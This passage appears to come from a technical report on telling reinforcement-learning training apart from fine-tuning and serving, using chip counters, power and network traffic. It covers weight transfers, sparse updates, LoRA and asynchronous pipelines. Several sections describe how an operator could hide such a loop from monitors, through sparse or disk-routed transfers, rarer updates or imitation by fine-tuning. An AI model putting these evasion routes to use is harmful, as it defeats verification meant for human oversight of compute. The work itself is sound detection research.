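The clock tests also suggest that arithmetic is not the only limit. When Sharma and colleagues lowered only the training clock to 1,200 megahertz for a 49-billion-weight model on 64 H100s, the whole loop slowed by 2 to 5 percent. Either the affected stages took no more than about a tenth of each update, or something other than arithmetic limited their speed.

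### The optimizer step

Besta and colleagues count 12 bytes of stored data per weight for the Adam optimizer, which keeps a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages. Each update reads and rewrites all 12 bytes. Including the gradient and the two-byte working copy of the weight, the update moves about 28 bytes through memory per weight.

Software usually divides this work among the chips. In the example above, each of the 32 chips would update one thirty-second of the weights and move about 12 gigabytes through memory, which takes roughly 4 milliseconds on an H100. The network exchange then splits into two parts, with each chip sending about 27 gigabytes of gradients before the update and another 27 gigabytes of updated weights after it.

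The step itself would therefore be far too short for a counter that reads once a second. The exchanges before and after it each last about half a second at the assumed network speed, unless they overlap with other work. They would be easier to detect if they cross a monitored network.

Some operators keep the optimizer's data in the host computer's memory to free space on the chips, as Zhou and colleagues did. For the 14-billion-weight model, up to 168 gigabytes could then move over PCIe in each direction, and on-chip counters record PCIe traffic. Besta and colleagues keep the data on the chips because these transfers can slow training.

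### What PPO's critic adds

*ReaL* (2024) counts six uses of a model in one PPO update. The policy generates responses. The reward model, reference model and critic each make a forward pass over them, and the software then trains the policy and the critic.

A critic as large as the policy doubles optimizer memory and gradient traffic. An observer might then find two sets of gradient exchanges instead of the one that GRPO would produce.

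That pattern is not dependable, however. Besta and colleagues describe systems that interleave the training of the two models, which would make the boundary between them harder to detect. Other systems use one network with two outputs, which eliminates most of the second model's computation.

### From arithmetic to time

Generation can take most of the time while doing only about 20 percent of the arithmetic. For a model with N weights, generating a token requires about 2N operations, a probability pass requires another 2N, and training requires 6N (2N forward and 4N backward). Generation therefore accounts for 2N of the 10N total.

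Suppose generation reaches 5 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed and the other passes reach 40 percent. Dividing each pass's amount of arithmetic by its speed gives relative times of 2/0.05 = 40 for generation, 2/0.4 = 5 for the probability pass and 6/0.4 = 15 for training. Generation then takes 40/60, or 67 percent, of the total time.

Generation's share depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. If the other passes run r times as fast as decode, the share is r/(r + 4). The table changes one assumption at a time.

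| Change to the example | Generation | Forward-only passes | Training | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 | 15 | 67% |
| Decode at 2% of peak | 100 | 5 | 15 | 83% |
| Decode at 10% of peak | 20 | 5 | 15 | 50% |
| Other passes at 20% of peak | 40 | 10 | 30 | 50% |
| Reference model added | 40 | 10 | 15 | 62% |
| Half the responses dropped before training | 40 | 5 | 7.5 | 76% |
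| Four rounds of training on each response | 40 | 5 | 60 | 38% |
| PPO's six uses, all models the same size | 40 | 15 | 30 | 47% |

The basic result is close to the roughly 70 percent that Gao and colleagues measured for GRPO-style training, but this doesn't confirm the assumed speeds because many other combinations give the same share. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports a generation share above 68.4 percent for training with four models. Decode would have to run at about 2 percent of peak to reach that figure, assuming PPO's six uses, models of equal size, and other passes at 40 percent of peak. Generation could plausibly be that slow on average because chips sit idle while the last responses finish.

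*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks down the time PPO takes with a 70-billion-weight model on 64 chips. Generation takes 30 to 45 seconds out of a total of 50 to 75 seconds, the reference pass takes 4 to 6, and four rounds of training take 8 to 12. Four rounds of training need 12 times as much arithmetic as one reference pass, according to the operation counts above, but they take only twice as long in this breakdown. These figures are a rough guide at best.

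The calculation also leaves out prompts, communication and attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. The formula in *LLM-PowerTrace* implies that a typical 7-billion-weight model (32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide) would do as much arithmetic for attention as for everything else once the text reaches around 27,000 tokens, so 2N is too low for very long responses.

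### Compared with supervised fine-tuning

*ReaL* describes the training part of the loop as an ordinary supervised iteration. GRPO also weights each token by its advantage, but this adds almost no computation. On the same model, chips and batch of text, the backward pass and optimizer step should therefore produce nearly the same power draw and traffic as in supervised training. *LLM-PowerTrace* supports this indirectly. In its tests on one type of chip with one fine-tuning method, energy per optimizer step rose almost linearly with the amount of arithmetic. None of these studies recorded reinforcement learning and supervised training side by side.

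Any difference would have to come from the work around those operations. A GRPO update usually makes at least one forward-only pass over each response, which basic supervised fine-tuning does not need. But fine-tuning jobs also stop to test the model on held-out examples, as *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) notes. Direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of better and worse responses, also normally uses a reference model, though it does not generate any responses.

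Sequence lengths vary in both kinds of training. If a developer fine-tunes on saved responses from the same policy, the lengths can be identical. The trend over time may be more useful. Rollouts often grow longer or shorter as the policy learns, while the average length in a shuffled, fixed dataset stays about the same. A developer could imitate this trend by sorting the dataset by length.

A reinforcement-learning run takes few optimizer steps before it returns to generation. The batch sizes that Sharma and colleagues report imply one step per update, and Zhou and colleagues split each update's responses into eight batches for their image task. Supervised fine-tuning can take hundreds of steps in a row, but it often pauses too. By default, the fine-tuning runs in *LLM-PowerTrace* saved the model every four optimizer steps, and power dropped each time. *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power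 Grids* (2024) shows a similar pattern for a small GPT-2 model on one AMD chip, which drew 250 to 330 watts during training and almost nothing during regular evaluations.

A break in training is therefore poor evidence of reinforcement learning. The chips' activity during the break is better evidence, because they sit idle while a model is being saved but run decode if a reinforcement-learning loop generates responses on them. A fine-tuning job can also run decode during a break if it tests its model by having it write answers.

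GRPO and fine-tuning on correct answers may also differ in the share of generated tokens they train on. In the earlier example with eight responses, GRPO trains on all eight, including the six wrong ones. Fine-tuning would use only the two correct ones, so if the responses were equally long, it would do a quarter as much training for the same amount of generation. But GRPO software may also drop responses, especially when a whole group earns the same reward, and a fine-tuning job can train on its two correct responses four times, which would make up the difference. An observer would also need to know how much text the operator had generated, which cannot be determined from readings of the training phase alone.

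### What low-rank adapters change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, called adapters. The forward and backward passes still run through every layer, but the backward pass skips the gradients for the frozen weights, which removes about half its arithmetic. Training then takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N. In the worked example, this raises generation's share of the time from 67 to 73 percent.

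The effect on traffic and memory is much larger. The table uses the 14-billion-weight model and assumes adapters with 100 million weights, ignoring attention.

| | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, operations per token | 28 billion | about 28 billion |
| Backward pass, operations per token | 56 billion | about 28 billion |
| Gradients to combine | 28 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Optimizer data | 168 GB | 1.2 GB |

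With LoRA, the gradient exchange and optimizer step shrink by a factor of 140, so two of the clearest signs of training become much harder to detect. The longer, more intense computation remains, though the ratio of backward to forward work falls from two to about one. These changes make training look more like inference, but they don't make reinforcement learning easier to distinguish from supervised fine-tuning, because LoRA changes both in the same way.

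LoRA also removes the need to store a separate reference model, because switching off the adapters restores the original. This saves memory, but the chips still have to run the reference pass, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists it as "free" with LoRA.

QLoRA, a variant that stores the frozen weights in four bits each, uses even less memory, but in *LLM-PowerTrace* it ran more slowly and consumed more energy than either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The chips have to convert the compressed weights before using them, and the operation counts above do not include that work.

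## Moving new weights from training to generation

Each update ends when the software passes the new weights to the generator. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute's models, describes a transfer after every training step. Most systems send the whole model each time, so the transfer size depends on the number of weights, regardless of the number or length of the rollouts.

### Why training and generation use different layouts

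Large models need several chips, and software can divide the weights among them in two main ways. Tensor parallelism splits every layer into pieces, one per chip, and the chips combine their partial results at each layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, and each chip passes its intermediate results to the next. Pipeline parallelism moves less data, but later chips wait for earlier ones unless several batches are in progress at once.

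Training usually needs to split the model across more chips than generation does because it stores much more data. The 14-billion-weight model from the earlier examples has 28 gigabytes of weights, 28 of gradients and 168 of optimizer data. Those 224 gigabytes need at least three 80-gigabyte chips, before counting intermediate results. For generation, the 28 gigabytes of weights fit on one chip with room left for key-value caches. Splitting each layer across more chips would add an exchange between them at every layer of every decode pass, so operators often prefer to run several copies of the model on a few chips each rather than one copy spread across many.

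*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips. Training splits the model across all eight chips, but generation can run faster with four copies of the model, each split across two chips.

The weights may also need converting, because generation software may reorder them, pack them together or round them to fewer bits to make decode faster (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026, *WeightBridge*). Both 235-billion-weight production models that Zhou and colleagues studied used one byte per weight for generation. When Jiang and colleagues timed Miles, an open-source training framework, the conversion alone took 0.59 seconds, more than three times the shortest possible time for the network transfer.

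### Resharding on four chips

Resharding converts the training layout into the generation layout. For example, a small network with two layers, A and B, can be split into four equal pieces by cutting each layer in half, giving A1, A2, B1 and B2. During training, each of four chips holds one piece. For generation, the operator wants two complete copies of the model, each on two chips.

| Chip | Holds in training | Needs for generation | Has to receive |
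|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A1, B1 | B1 from chip 3 |
| 2 | A2 | A2, B2 | B2 from chip 4 |
| 3 | B1 | A1, B1 | A1 from chip 1 |
| 4 | B2 | A2, B2 | A2 from chip 2 |

Each chip keeps its own quarter of the model and receives one other quarter, so the four chips together move one model's worth of data. For the 14-billion-weight model, that is 28 gigabytes, or 7 per chip. Cruder software would move 84 gigabytes, because each chip would receive all three of the quarters it lacks and then delete what it doesn't need. When training resumes, the chips can delete the extra quarters, so no weights have to travel back.

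If generation runs on separate chips, those chips start with none of the new weights. They must then receive 56 gigabytes to fill two copies, although the trainer can send just 28 if the generating chips pass the pieces on to each other.

### When training and generation share chips

HybridFlow, released as the veRL framework, reshards the policy in place, switching between its training and generation layouts without keeping a second copy of the weights in memory. *ReaL* describes a system that can also move a model to a different group of chips for each use. The software estimates how long different arrangements would take, including the time to move the weights, and searches for a fast one. On 64 chips, a single use of one model has more than 500 possible arrangements. In tests with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion weights on 8 to 128 H100s, the complete system ran up to 3.58 times as fast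 as existing ones.

Some systems don't reshard the weights between training and generation. Sheng and colleagues note that NeMo-Aligner, another training framework, splits the model the same way for both. The new weights are already in place for generation, so there is no transfer to detect.

Even with resharding, a network monitor might not record the transfer. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that weight transfers on shared chips usually stay within a single process or server. This is plausible for models that fit on one server, but it probably doesn't hold for the largest ones. For example, one production run that Zhou and colleagues describe trained a 235-billion-weight model on 128 shared chips, with its layers divided into eight pipeline stages. For generation, each group of eight chips held a full copy of the model.

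Suppose each server has eight chips and each stage occupies two servers, which would be a normal arrangement. A server would then hold at most one eighth of the model during training but need all of it for generation. At one byte per weight, each server would have to receive about 206 gigabytes from other servers on every update, or 3.3 terabytes in total across all 16 servers. A network monitor could record that traffic, but the traffic might be hard to identify because the same links carry gradients and intermediate results during training.

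### Sending weights to separate chips

In the simplest method, a broadcast, the training chips collect the weights on one chip, which sends them to all the generating chips. Zhou and colleagues also describe a method in which the trainer saves the weights to disk and the generation software reloads them. This method is slow, but it suits runs that add and remove generating chips.

Weight transfers can take up a large part of an update. Sheng and colleagues cite a share of up to 36.4 percent for a 70-billion-weight model when training and generation run on different chips. Jiang and colleagues found that chips in one production run spent up to 27 percent of the total time waiting for weights. But Sharma and colleagues treat the transfer as too short to justify its own clock setting.

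Much of the delay comes from unnecessary traffic. A broadcast sends every generating chip the full model, even if the chip needs only an eighth of it. A more direct method sends each chip only its share, but one trainer may then have to send the same piece to many chips. WeightBridge plans the transfers in advance so that the trainers together send each weight only once. The generating servers exchange pieces over the network until each has what it needs, then distribute them among their own chips over NVLink.

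Jiang and colleagues give the shortest possible transfer time as

T_min = max(M / B_T, M_v / B_v),

where M is the size of the model, B_T the combined sending speed of the trainers, M_v the amount that generating server v needs and B_v the speed at which it can receive. The maximum covers every generating server. In their test with a 30-billion-weight model, each generating server needed all 61 gigabytes and could receive 400 gigabytes a second, so the minimum was 0.15 seconds. WeightBridge took 0.18. The table compares this with other measurements.

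| Source | Model | Hardware | Method | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, 61 GB | 32 H100 | Broadcast with Miles | 3.57 s |
| | | | WeightBridge | 0.18 s |
| | Kimi-K2, 2.05 TB | 512 H100 | Broadcast with Miles | about 43 s |
| | | | WeightBridge | about 2.7 s |
| Hu and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion weights | 128 H100, slow network | Broadcast | 45.6 s |
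| | Kimi-K2, 1 trillion weights | Thousands of chips | Moonshot AI's checkpoint engine | about 20 s |

The two times for Kimi-K2 on 512 chips are calculated from the formula and the ratios that Jiang and colleagues report. The last row is a figure that Hu and colleagues repeat from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi. They also list 740 seconds for Miles with a model of about a trillion weights, 17 times the figure implied by the WeightBridge tests. Transfer time evidently depends heavily on hardware and settings, so an observer couldn't work out a model's size from it and would do better to count the bytes transferred.

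### What travels in each direction

At two bytes per weight, one copy of a policy with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes. The generator sends back about eight bytes per token, four to identify the token and four for its probability. For an update with 1,024 responses of 8,192 tokens each, the rollouts total 1,024 × 8,192 × 8 bytes, or about 67 megabytes. The weights sent to the generator are about 2,000 times as large as the rollouts it returns. On a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, the weights take 112 seconds and the rollouts about a twentieth of a second.

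An ordinary service loads its weights when the operator deploys the model or adds capacity, and may then run for weeks without changing them. A single fine-tune requires moving the finished weights once, or not at all if the same chips then serve the model. Over 200 updates, the reinforcement-learning loop sends 28 terabytes to each generating copy that receives its weights directly from the trainer, compared with 140 gigabytes for the single fine-tune.

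### Sending only the weights that changed

These amounts assume that the trainer sends every weight, but an update changes very few weights in the two-byte format that the generator uses. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared the weights before and after each optimizer step in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. On average, about 99 percent were identical in that format, and the share never fell below 98 percent in 400 steps.

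The reason is that the two-byte format, BF16, rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical step at the learning rate Miahi and Belilovsky used is about 0.000003, some 26 times too small. These steps accumulate in the trainer's four-byte copy, so the rounded weight changes only after many steps in the same direction. A higher learning rate would change more weights at once, but training became unstable at rates above about 0.000005.

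Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. In a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, each update changed between 0.60 and 0.70 percent of the two-byte weights, but over 99 percent of the weights in the four-byte copy. The two-byte range held across five kinds of reinforcement learning, including asynchronous training and multi-step tasks. In each of four models with 8 to 671 billion weights, at least 98 percent of the two-byte weights were unchanged. Two groups obtained similar results with different models and software, so the finding is probably not specific to one setup.

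The changed weights are scattered throughout the model. About 95 percent of the model's separate blocks of weights contained at least one change, so the trainer can't simply skip the blocks that stayed the same. It has to send the position of each changed weight along with its new value. With four bytes for the position and two for the value, the saving compared with sending everything is

2 / (6ρ) = 1 / (3ρ),

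where ρ is the share of weights that changed. At 0.62 percent, the transfer becomes 54 times smaller. Compressing the positions and values reduces the cost to about 3.2 bytes per changed weight, and the transfer is then about 100 times smaller than the original.

The generator gets exactly the weights it would get from a full transfer. Hu and colleagues confirmed this on every update of a 500-step run, so the method does not reduce training quality. On the slow network in the table above, it cut the transfer time for the 106-billion-weight model from 45.6 seconds to 2.26 seconds, even without the extra compression. Their times for the 671-billion-weight model are projections, because running it on separate pools would have required more than their 128 chips.

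Low-rank adapters also shrink the transfer, because the generator needs only the new adapters. Hu and colleagues send these in full because nearly every adapter weight changes on each update. The next table applies each method to the 70-billion-weight example, assuming that the measured shares of changed weights hold at this size and that the adapters have 500 million weights, the same proportion as in the earlier LoRA example.

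| What the trainer sends | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Compared with the returning rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 112 s | 2,100 times as large |
| All weights, one byte each | 70 GB | 56 s | 1,000 times |
| Changed weights, two-byte format, compressed | 1.4 GB | 1.1 s | 21 times |
| Adapters only | 1 GB | 0.8 s | 15 times |
| Changed weights, one-byte format | 0.14 GB | 0.1 s | 2 times |

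The last row uses a measurement from the 30-billion-weight model, where only 0.066 percent of weights changed in a one-byte format. Coarser formats register fewer changes. In this case, the large difference between outgoing and returning traffic almost disappears.

### Training over the internet

Large transfers cause the most trouble when the generating chips are far away. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, with computers in many locations. Distributing its 62 gigabytes of weights took an average of 14 minutes per round, according to Miahi and Belilovsky. This is about 0.6 gigabits a second, well within the range of an office internet connection.

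Miahi and Belilovsky later tested their method, PULSESync, on the public internet. The trainers had fast connections and sent the changed weights through relays to computers around the world that generated text. For two 7-billion-weight Qwen models, one trained on mathematics and one on code, uploads averaged 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes. At the speed implied by the INTELLECT-2 figures, an upload of that size would take about 1.5 seconds.

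They calculate that if a 7-billion-weight run does 50 seconds of work between transfers and sends all the weights each time, it needs about 20 gigabits a second to keep its chips busy 90 percent of the time. With PULSESync, it needs about 0.2 gigabits a second. The slow network cables that Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft treaty might therefore interfere with full weight transfers but have almost no effect on a generator that receives only the changes.

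The trainers can also be far apart. In a method called DiLoCo, each trainer takes several optimizer steps alone before exchanging its accumulated changes with the others. Miahi and Belilovsky made this exchange sparse as well, which cut the data exchanged from 30.5 gigabytes to 1.77 for a 7-billion-weight model and the bandwidth needed from about 44 gigabits a second to 2.6. Accuracy matched that of ordinary DiLoCo in four models, but the tests covered only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion weights. If the method works at larger scale, slow cables would be less of a barrier to training as well as to generation.

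### The pattern a network monitor could look for

When a run uses separate chips for training and generation and transfers all the weights, the same generating servers receive the same large amount of data after every update and send back far less. The time between transfers varies with the length of the responses, but an observer could still search for the repeated transfer size.

Two hundred such transfers would be strong evidence against a single round of generation and fine-tuning, but repeating that procedure also moves new weights each time. The measurements above don't show how often ordinary services produce similar traffic. Jiang, Hu, Miahi and their colleagues timed transfers to make them faster, and did not test whether an outsider could recognize them.

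Coarse network logs might be enough to detect full weight transfers. A five-minute average hides short bursts but preserves the total number of bytes, so a 140-gigabyte transfer raises it by 3.7 gigabits a second. If updates come ten minutes apart, high and low readings would alternate. If they come two minutes apart, every reading would include two or three transfers, and individual bursts would no longer be visible. The generating servers would still receive far more data than prompts alone could explain.

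The chips' own counters are less suitable because they can miss short transfers. In most servers the network card reaches the chip over PCIe, so the PCIe counter should register weights arriving from another machine. But Nvidia's standard reading covers only about 20 milliseconds at a time, so an observer who polls it once a second would catch a 0.18-second transfer about one time in five. Slower transfers are easier to catch, including those that pass through the host computer's memory so that the chips can keep working.

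Sparse transfers are much harder to notice. A 1.4-gigabyte transfer spread evenly over a ten-minute update averages about 19 megabits a second, comparable to a high-quality video stream. If the operator sends each update in one burst, the repetition might still be detectable, because the uploads in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs stayed close to 108 megabytes throughout training. Operators may use sparse transfers only to save time, so a monitor that looks for bursts the size of the model could miss an ordinary run that isn't trying to avoid detection.

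### Traffic that looks similar

Ordinary serving can also send large amounts of data into generating chips, because some services run prefill and decode on separate chips and send the key-value cache from the prefill chips to the decode chips. In a typical 70-billion-weight design (80 layers, each storing eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token), the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token. A 2,000-token prompt then produces 0.66 gigabytes, and about 214 such prompts add up to a full copy of the weights. Total volume is therefore a poor test for weight transfers in a busy service. Timing may be more helpful, because cache traffic comes in many small pieces and follows customer demand, while a weight transfer reaches every copy of the model at about the same time.

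A service that adds chips when demand rises also loads complete models onto them. In the simplest case, each new chip starts empty, loads the weights once and then serves customers. Reinforcement learning replaces the weights on chips that already hold a model of exactly the same size. Releasing a new version of a model does this too, but seldom hundreds of times in a row. A service that keeps swapping many models on the same chips is harder to distinguish from reinforcement learning. Differences in the models' sizes might help, unless they are all variants of one original.

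Adapters make this problem worse. A company that customizes a model for many customers may load a different adapter for each request. Those loads could be as large and as frequent as adapter updates in a training run. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to find out whether the chips keep receiving new adapters or reload a fixed collection, which encrypted traffic doesn't directly reveal.

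Saving a model during training usually sends data from the trainer to storage, not to the generators. A full save of the 70-billion-weight model with its optimizer data would be about 980 gigabytes, seven times the weights alone. But if a reinforcement-learning run updates its generators through disk, the trainer writes the weights to storage and the generators read them from there. A monitor would have to connect the two flows to recognize the transfer. Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, combines this route with sparse updates. According to Hu and colleagues, generating clusters in different places rebuild the current weights from a chain of changes kept in ordinary cloud storage. To a monitor outside one of those clusters, the updates might look like routine downloads.

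Supervised fine-tuning could imitate this pattern most closely if a developer saved the model every few minutes and had separate chips load each version and answer test questions. Those chips would repeatedly receive new weights and then generate text, as in reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning could continue without their answers, whereas a reinforcement-learning trainer has to receive rollouts before it can continue. In the 70-billion-weight example, those rollouts total only 67 megabytes per update, which could easily go unnoticed among other traffic.

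## Taking turns, separate pools and asynchronous running

The same generation, scoring and training can produce very different hardware readings depending on where and when each part runs. In a colocated run, generation and training take turns on the same chips, while in a disaggregated run each has its own pool. The pools can run synchronously, with one idle while the other works, or asynchronously, with both working at once on different batches of rollouts.

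### One update in each arrangement

On a colocated chip, an update begins with decode, which tails off as responses finish. The chip then waits for the slowest response in the cluster. Next, the software moves the generator's data out of the chip's memory and the trainer's data in, and the chip runs forward and backward passes until the optimizer step. All the chips run on the same schedule, so the cluster as a whole repeats this cycle with the same period as each chip.

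Jacob and colleagues found that switching between the two phases took 0.2 to 3.6 percent of chip-hours. In their mathematics run on eight H200s, the share was 1.3 percent, or roughly nine seconds of an update that lasted about 689 seconds. The chips do no useful arithmetic during the switch, but a lot of data moves between them and the host computer. Counters polled once a second could probably detect the switch as a short idle spell with heavy PCIe traffic.

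When generation and training run synchronously on separate pools of chips, each generating chip alternates between decoding and waiting, and each training chip alternates between training and waiting. Someone who could monitor both pools would see them busy at opposite times.

In an asynchronous run, the generator starts the next batch while the trainer works on the previous one. A generating chip can decode without a break, and a training chip can keep training if rollouts arrive fast enough. The cluster as a whole then does both kinds of work all the time.

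Sharma and colleagues estimate the time for one update as

T = T_gen + T_train + T_rest, when the phases take turns, and

T = max(T_gen, T_train), when they overlap.

T_rest covers smaller jobs such as scoring and weight transfer.

Suppose that on 32 chips, generation takes 140 seconds, training takes 60, and everything else takes no time. A colocated run then needs 200 seconds per update. The table first shows separate pools of 32 chips each, so both phases take as long as before. In the last row, the training pool has only 14 chips, and training takes 137 seconds if it slows down in proportion.

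| Arrangement | Chips | Update time | Generating chips busy | Training chips busy | Chip-seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocated | 32 shared | 200 s | 100% (shared) | 100% (shared) | 6,400 |
| Separate, synchronous | 32 + 32 | 200 s | 70% | 30% | 12,800 |
| Asynchronous | 32 + 32 | 140 s | 100% | 43% | 8,960 |
| Asynchronous, balanced | 32 + 14 | 140 s | 100% | 98% | 6,440 |

On the same 64 chips, overlapping the phases makes updates 1.43 times as fast. Overlap can at most double the speed, and only when both phases take equally long. The balanced asynchronous run is 1.43 times as fast as the colocated run but uses 1.44 times as many chips, so it gains nothing per chip.

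However, the table leaves out the main practical advantage of asynchronous running, which is that a generating chip can start new responses as soon as old ones end. The table counts a chip as busy for the full 140 seconds, even if it finished its own responses after 80 seconds and then waited for the other chips.

### Policy age

When generation and training overlap, the trainer uses rollouts from older weights. While the trainer works on batch 1, the generator produces batch 2 with the weights it has. By the time the trainer starts on batch 2, it has updated its weights once, so those rollouts have a policy age of 1. In a colocated run that takes one optimizer step per update, the policy age is always 0.

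*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides policy age into the part that builds up during generation and the part that builds up while the finished response waits for the trainer. Long responses add to the first part, and a trainer that can't keep up adds to the second.

Many systems limit policy age because older rollouts reflect what an earlier policy would have done. Sharma and colleagues ran their asynchronous tests at ages of 1 and 2. *DORA* (2026), which describes another asynchronous system, sets a limit of 3 and reports almost no loss of quality. In its logs of 365,120 responses, 58.9 percent of those with an age of 0 were correct, compared with 55.6 percent of those with an age of 1, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems tend to produce longer responses, which are more likely to still be in progress when the weights change.

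That result concerns response quality, and training on the responses could still become unstable. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) tested stability in plain GRPO, without correction for older rollouts. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of training steps between weight transfers.

An operator trying to hide the loop could send new weights less often, so that a network monitor had fewer transfers to find, but the policy would then learn more slowly. Sending weights a tenth as often would mean cutting the learning rate to about a tenth. Methods that correct for older rollouts might avoid part of this slowdown.

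### Draining the generator or updating it in flight

A generator that is already working can load new weights in two ways. With drained updates, it first finishes every response in progress, so some chips may still have to wait for the longest responses. With in-flight updates, the software pauses generation partway through the responses, loads the new weights, rebuilds the key-value caches and resumes. It rebuilds the caches because the old weights produced the keys and values in them.

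Rebuilding the caches could be easy to detect. Suppose a chip is generating 64 responses with a 7-billion-weight model, and each response has reached 5,000 tokens. The chip has to process 320,000 tokens again, at about 14 billion operations each. At 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, this takes about 11 seconds of heavy arithmetic. If all the generating chips update together, they all do this at the same time, just after receiving new weights. Ordinary customer services seldom need to recompute every cache at once, so this pattern might be a useful sign of reinforcement learning. None of the studies discussed here tested it.

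Some systems skip the cache rebuild. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the old caches and continues generating with the new weights. In its tests, this matched the responses the newest policy would have produced only slightly less closely than rebuilding the caches did. Both methods stayed closer to the newest policy than conventional training with the same maximum policy age. The tests used responses of up to 2,048 tokens, much shorter than many reasoning rollouts. Skipping the rebuild also removes the 11-second burst, leaving only a brief pause while the weights load.

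### Keeping the generator full

PipelineRL sends new weights after every optimizer step and starts a new response whenever one finishes. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with 128 H100s, 48 for generation and 80 for training. Each generating chip kept 64 responses in progress, so the decode load should be nearly constant, with no tail at the end of a batch.

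The maximum policy age, counted in optimizer steps, is

g_max = ⌈H·I·L / (L̄·B)⌉,

where H is the number of responses in progress on each generating chip, I the number of those chips, L the longest response length, L̄ the average length and B the number of responses used in each optimizer step. The brackets mean rounding up. With 48 chips and 1,024 responses per step, H·I is three times B. A response of average length therefore spans about three optimizer steps, and one that is 16 times as long spans 48.

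In the actual run, some tokens were more than 50,000 training samples old, or about 49 optimizer steps. That is far beyond DORA's limit of 3 steps, but only the early tokens of very long responses get that old. PipelineRL's rollouts matched the current policy about as closely, by a statistical measure, as those from conventional training with eight optimizer steps per round of generation.

PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training that took 32 optimizer steps per round. Conventional training became unstable at 64 steps. Piché and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fuller batches on the generating chips. The factor of two is approximate because they estimated part of the conventional system's speed from smaller tests instead of running it on all 128 chips.

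In *Laminar*, Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that in-flight updates waste time rebuilding caches, and report that mixing several policy versions within one response slowed learning. Piché and colleagues found no such harm in their runs, where the reward after a given number of samples matched conventional training with 8 or 16 steps per round. Their evidence comes from one small model on one kind of task, so the question remains open.

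Laminar generates each response with a single version of the weights. The trainer sends new weights to one generating machine, which passes them along a chain to the others. Each machine stores them in its host memory, and each copy of the generation software loads them when it finishes its batch, so the chips change weights at different times. Every five seconds, the software also checks for chips with only a few long responses left and moves those responses onto fewer chips, so that the freed chips can load the newest weights. Laminar has no fixed limit on policy age, which depends on how long each response takes and how fast the trainer works.

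The network traffic would still be conspicuous. For a 72-billion-weight model, Laminar's transfer from the first machine to 127 others takes less than 1.6 seconds. At two bytes per weight, about 144 gigabytes would arrive at each machine at almost the same time. The chips might not load the weights until minutes later, so a monitor that looked only for changes in their activity at the moment of transfer could miss the connection between the transfer and the loading.

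Sheng and colleagues report that Laminar trained up to 5.48 times as fast as existing systems on a cluster of 1,024 chips. *Relax* (2026) cites a training speed-up of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, another asynchronous system. Overlap alone can at most double the speed, so the rest must come from fuller batches, less waiting and differences in the software. Both figures are best cases, so an observer could not use them to predict the timing of a typical run.

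### Energy savings as evidence of waiting

Lowering a chip's clock speed saves energy with little slowdown if the chip is often idle. The clock-speed tests by Sharma and colleagues at Nvidia therefore give indirect evidence of how long chips wait in each arrangement. They used GRPO to train two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-Super-49B, on H100s and the newer GB200s. For each setting, they measured energy per training token across all the chips in the run, including idle ones, and averaged four pairs of runs.

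| Arrangement | Model | Chips (generating + training) | Generation / training clock, MHz | Energy saved | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocated | Qwen | 32 H100, shared | 1,800 / 1,500 | 8.3% | −1.0% |
| | Qwen | 16 GB200, shared | 1,875 / 1,020 | 11.5% | −0.7% |
| | Nemotron | 32 GB200, shared | 1,800 / 1,500 | 5.1% | −1.8% |
| Separate, synchronous | Qwen | 8 + 32 H100 | 1,500 / 1,200 | 28.2% | −0.4% |
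| | Nemotron | 16 + 64 H100 | 1,350 / 1,350 | 26.1% | −1.2% |
| | Qwen | 12 + 24 GB200 | 1,800 / 1,400 | 14.3% | −0.4% |
| Asynchronous, drained | Nemotron | 16 + 64 H100 | 1,725 / 810 | 21.9% | −1.8% |
| Asynchronous, in flight | Nemotron | 16 + 64 H100 | 1,725 / 1,200 | 21.7% | +1.5% |
| | Qwen | 4 + 16 GB200 | 1,900 / 1,400 | 8.9% | −1.2% |

In the fairest comparison, which used the same model (Qwen), workload and type of chip (H100), separate synchronous pools saved 28.2 percent and a colocated run saved 8.3 percent. Sharma and colleagues explain that each separate pool waits while the other works, and that lower clocks reduce the energy it uses while waiting. In the run with 8 generating and 32 training chips, if generation took 70 percent of each update, the 40 chips would spend 62 percent of their combined time waiting.

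Their more detailed results support this explanation. When they set both working clocks to 1,980 megahertz, the usual peak, separate pools of H100s running Qwen still used 8 to 13 percent less energy, while colocated H100s used slightly more. Since the working clocks were no lower than usual, the saving with separate pools probably came from lower clocks during waiting.

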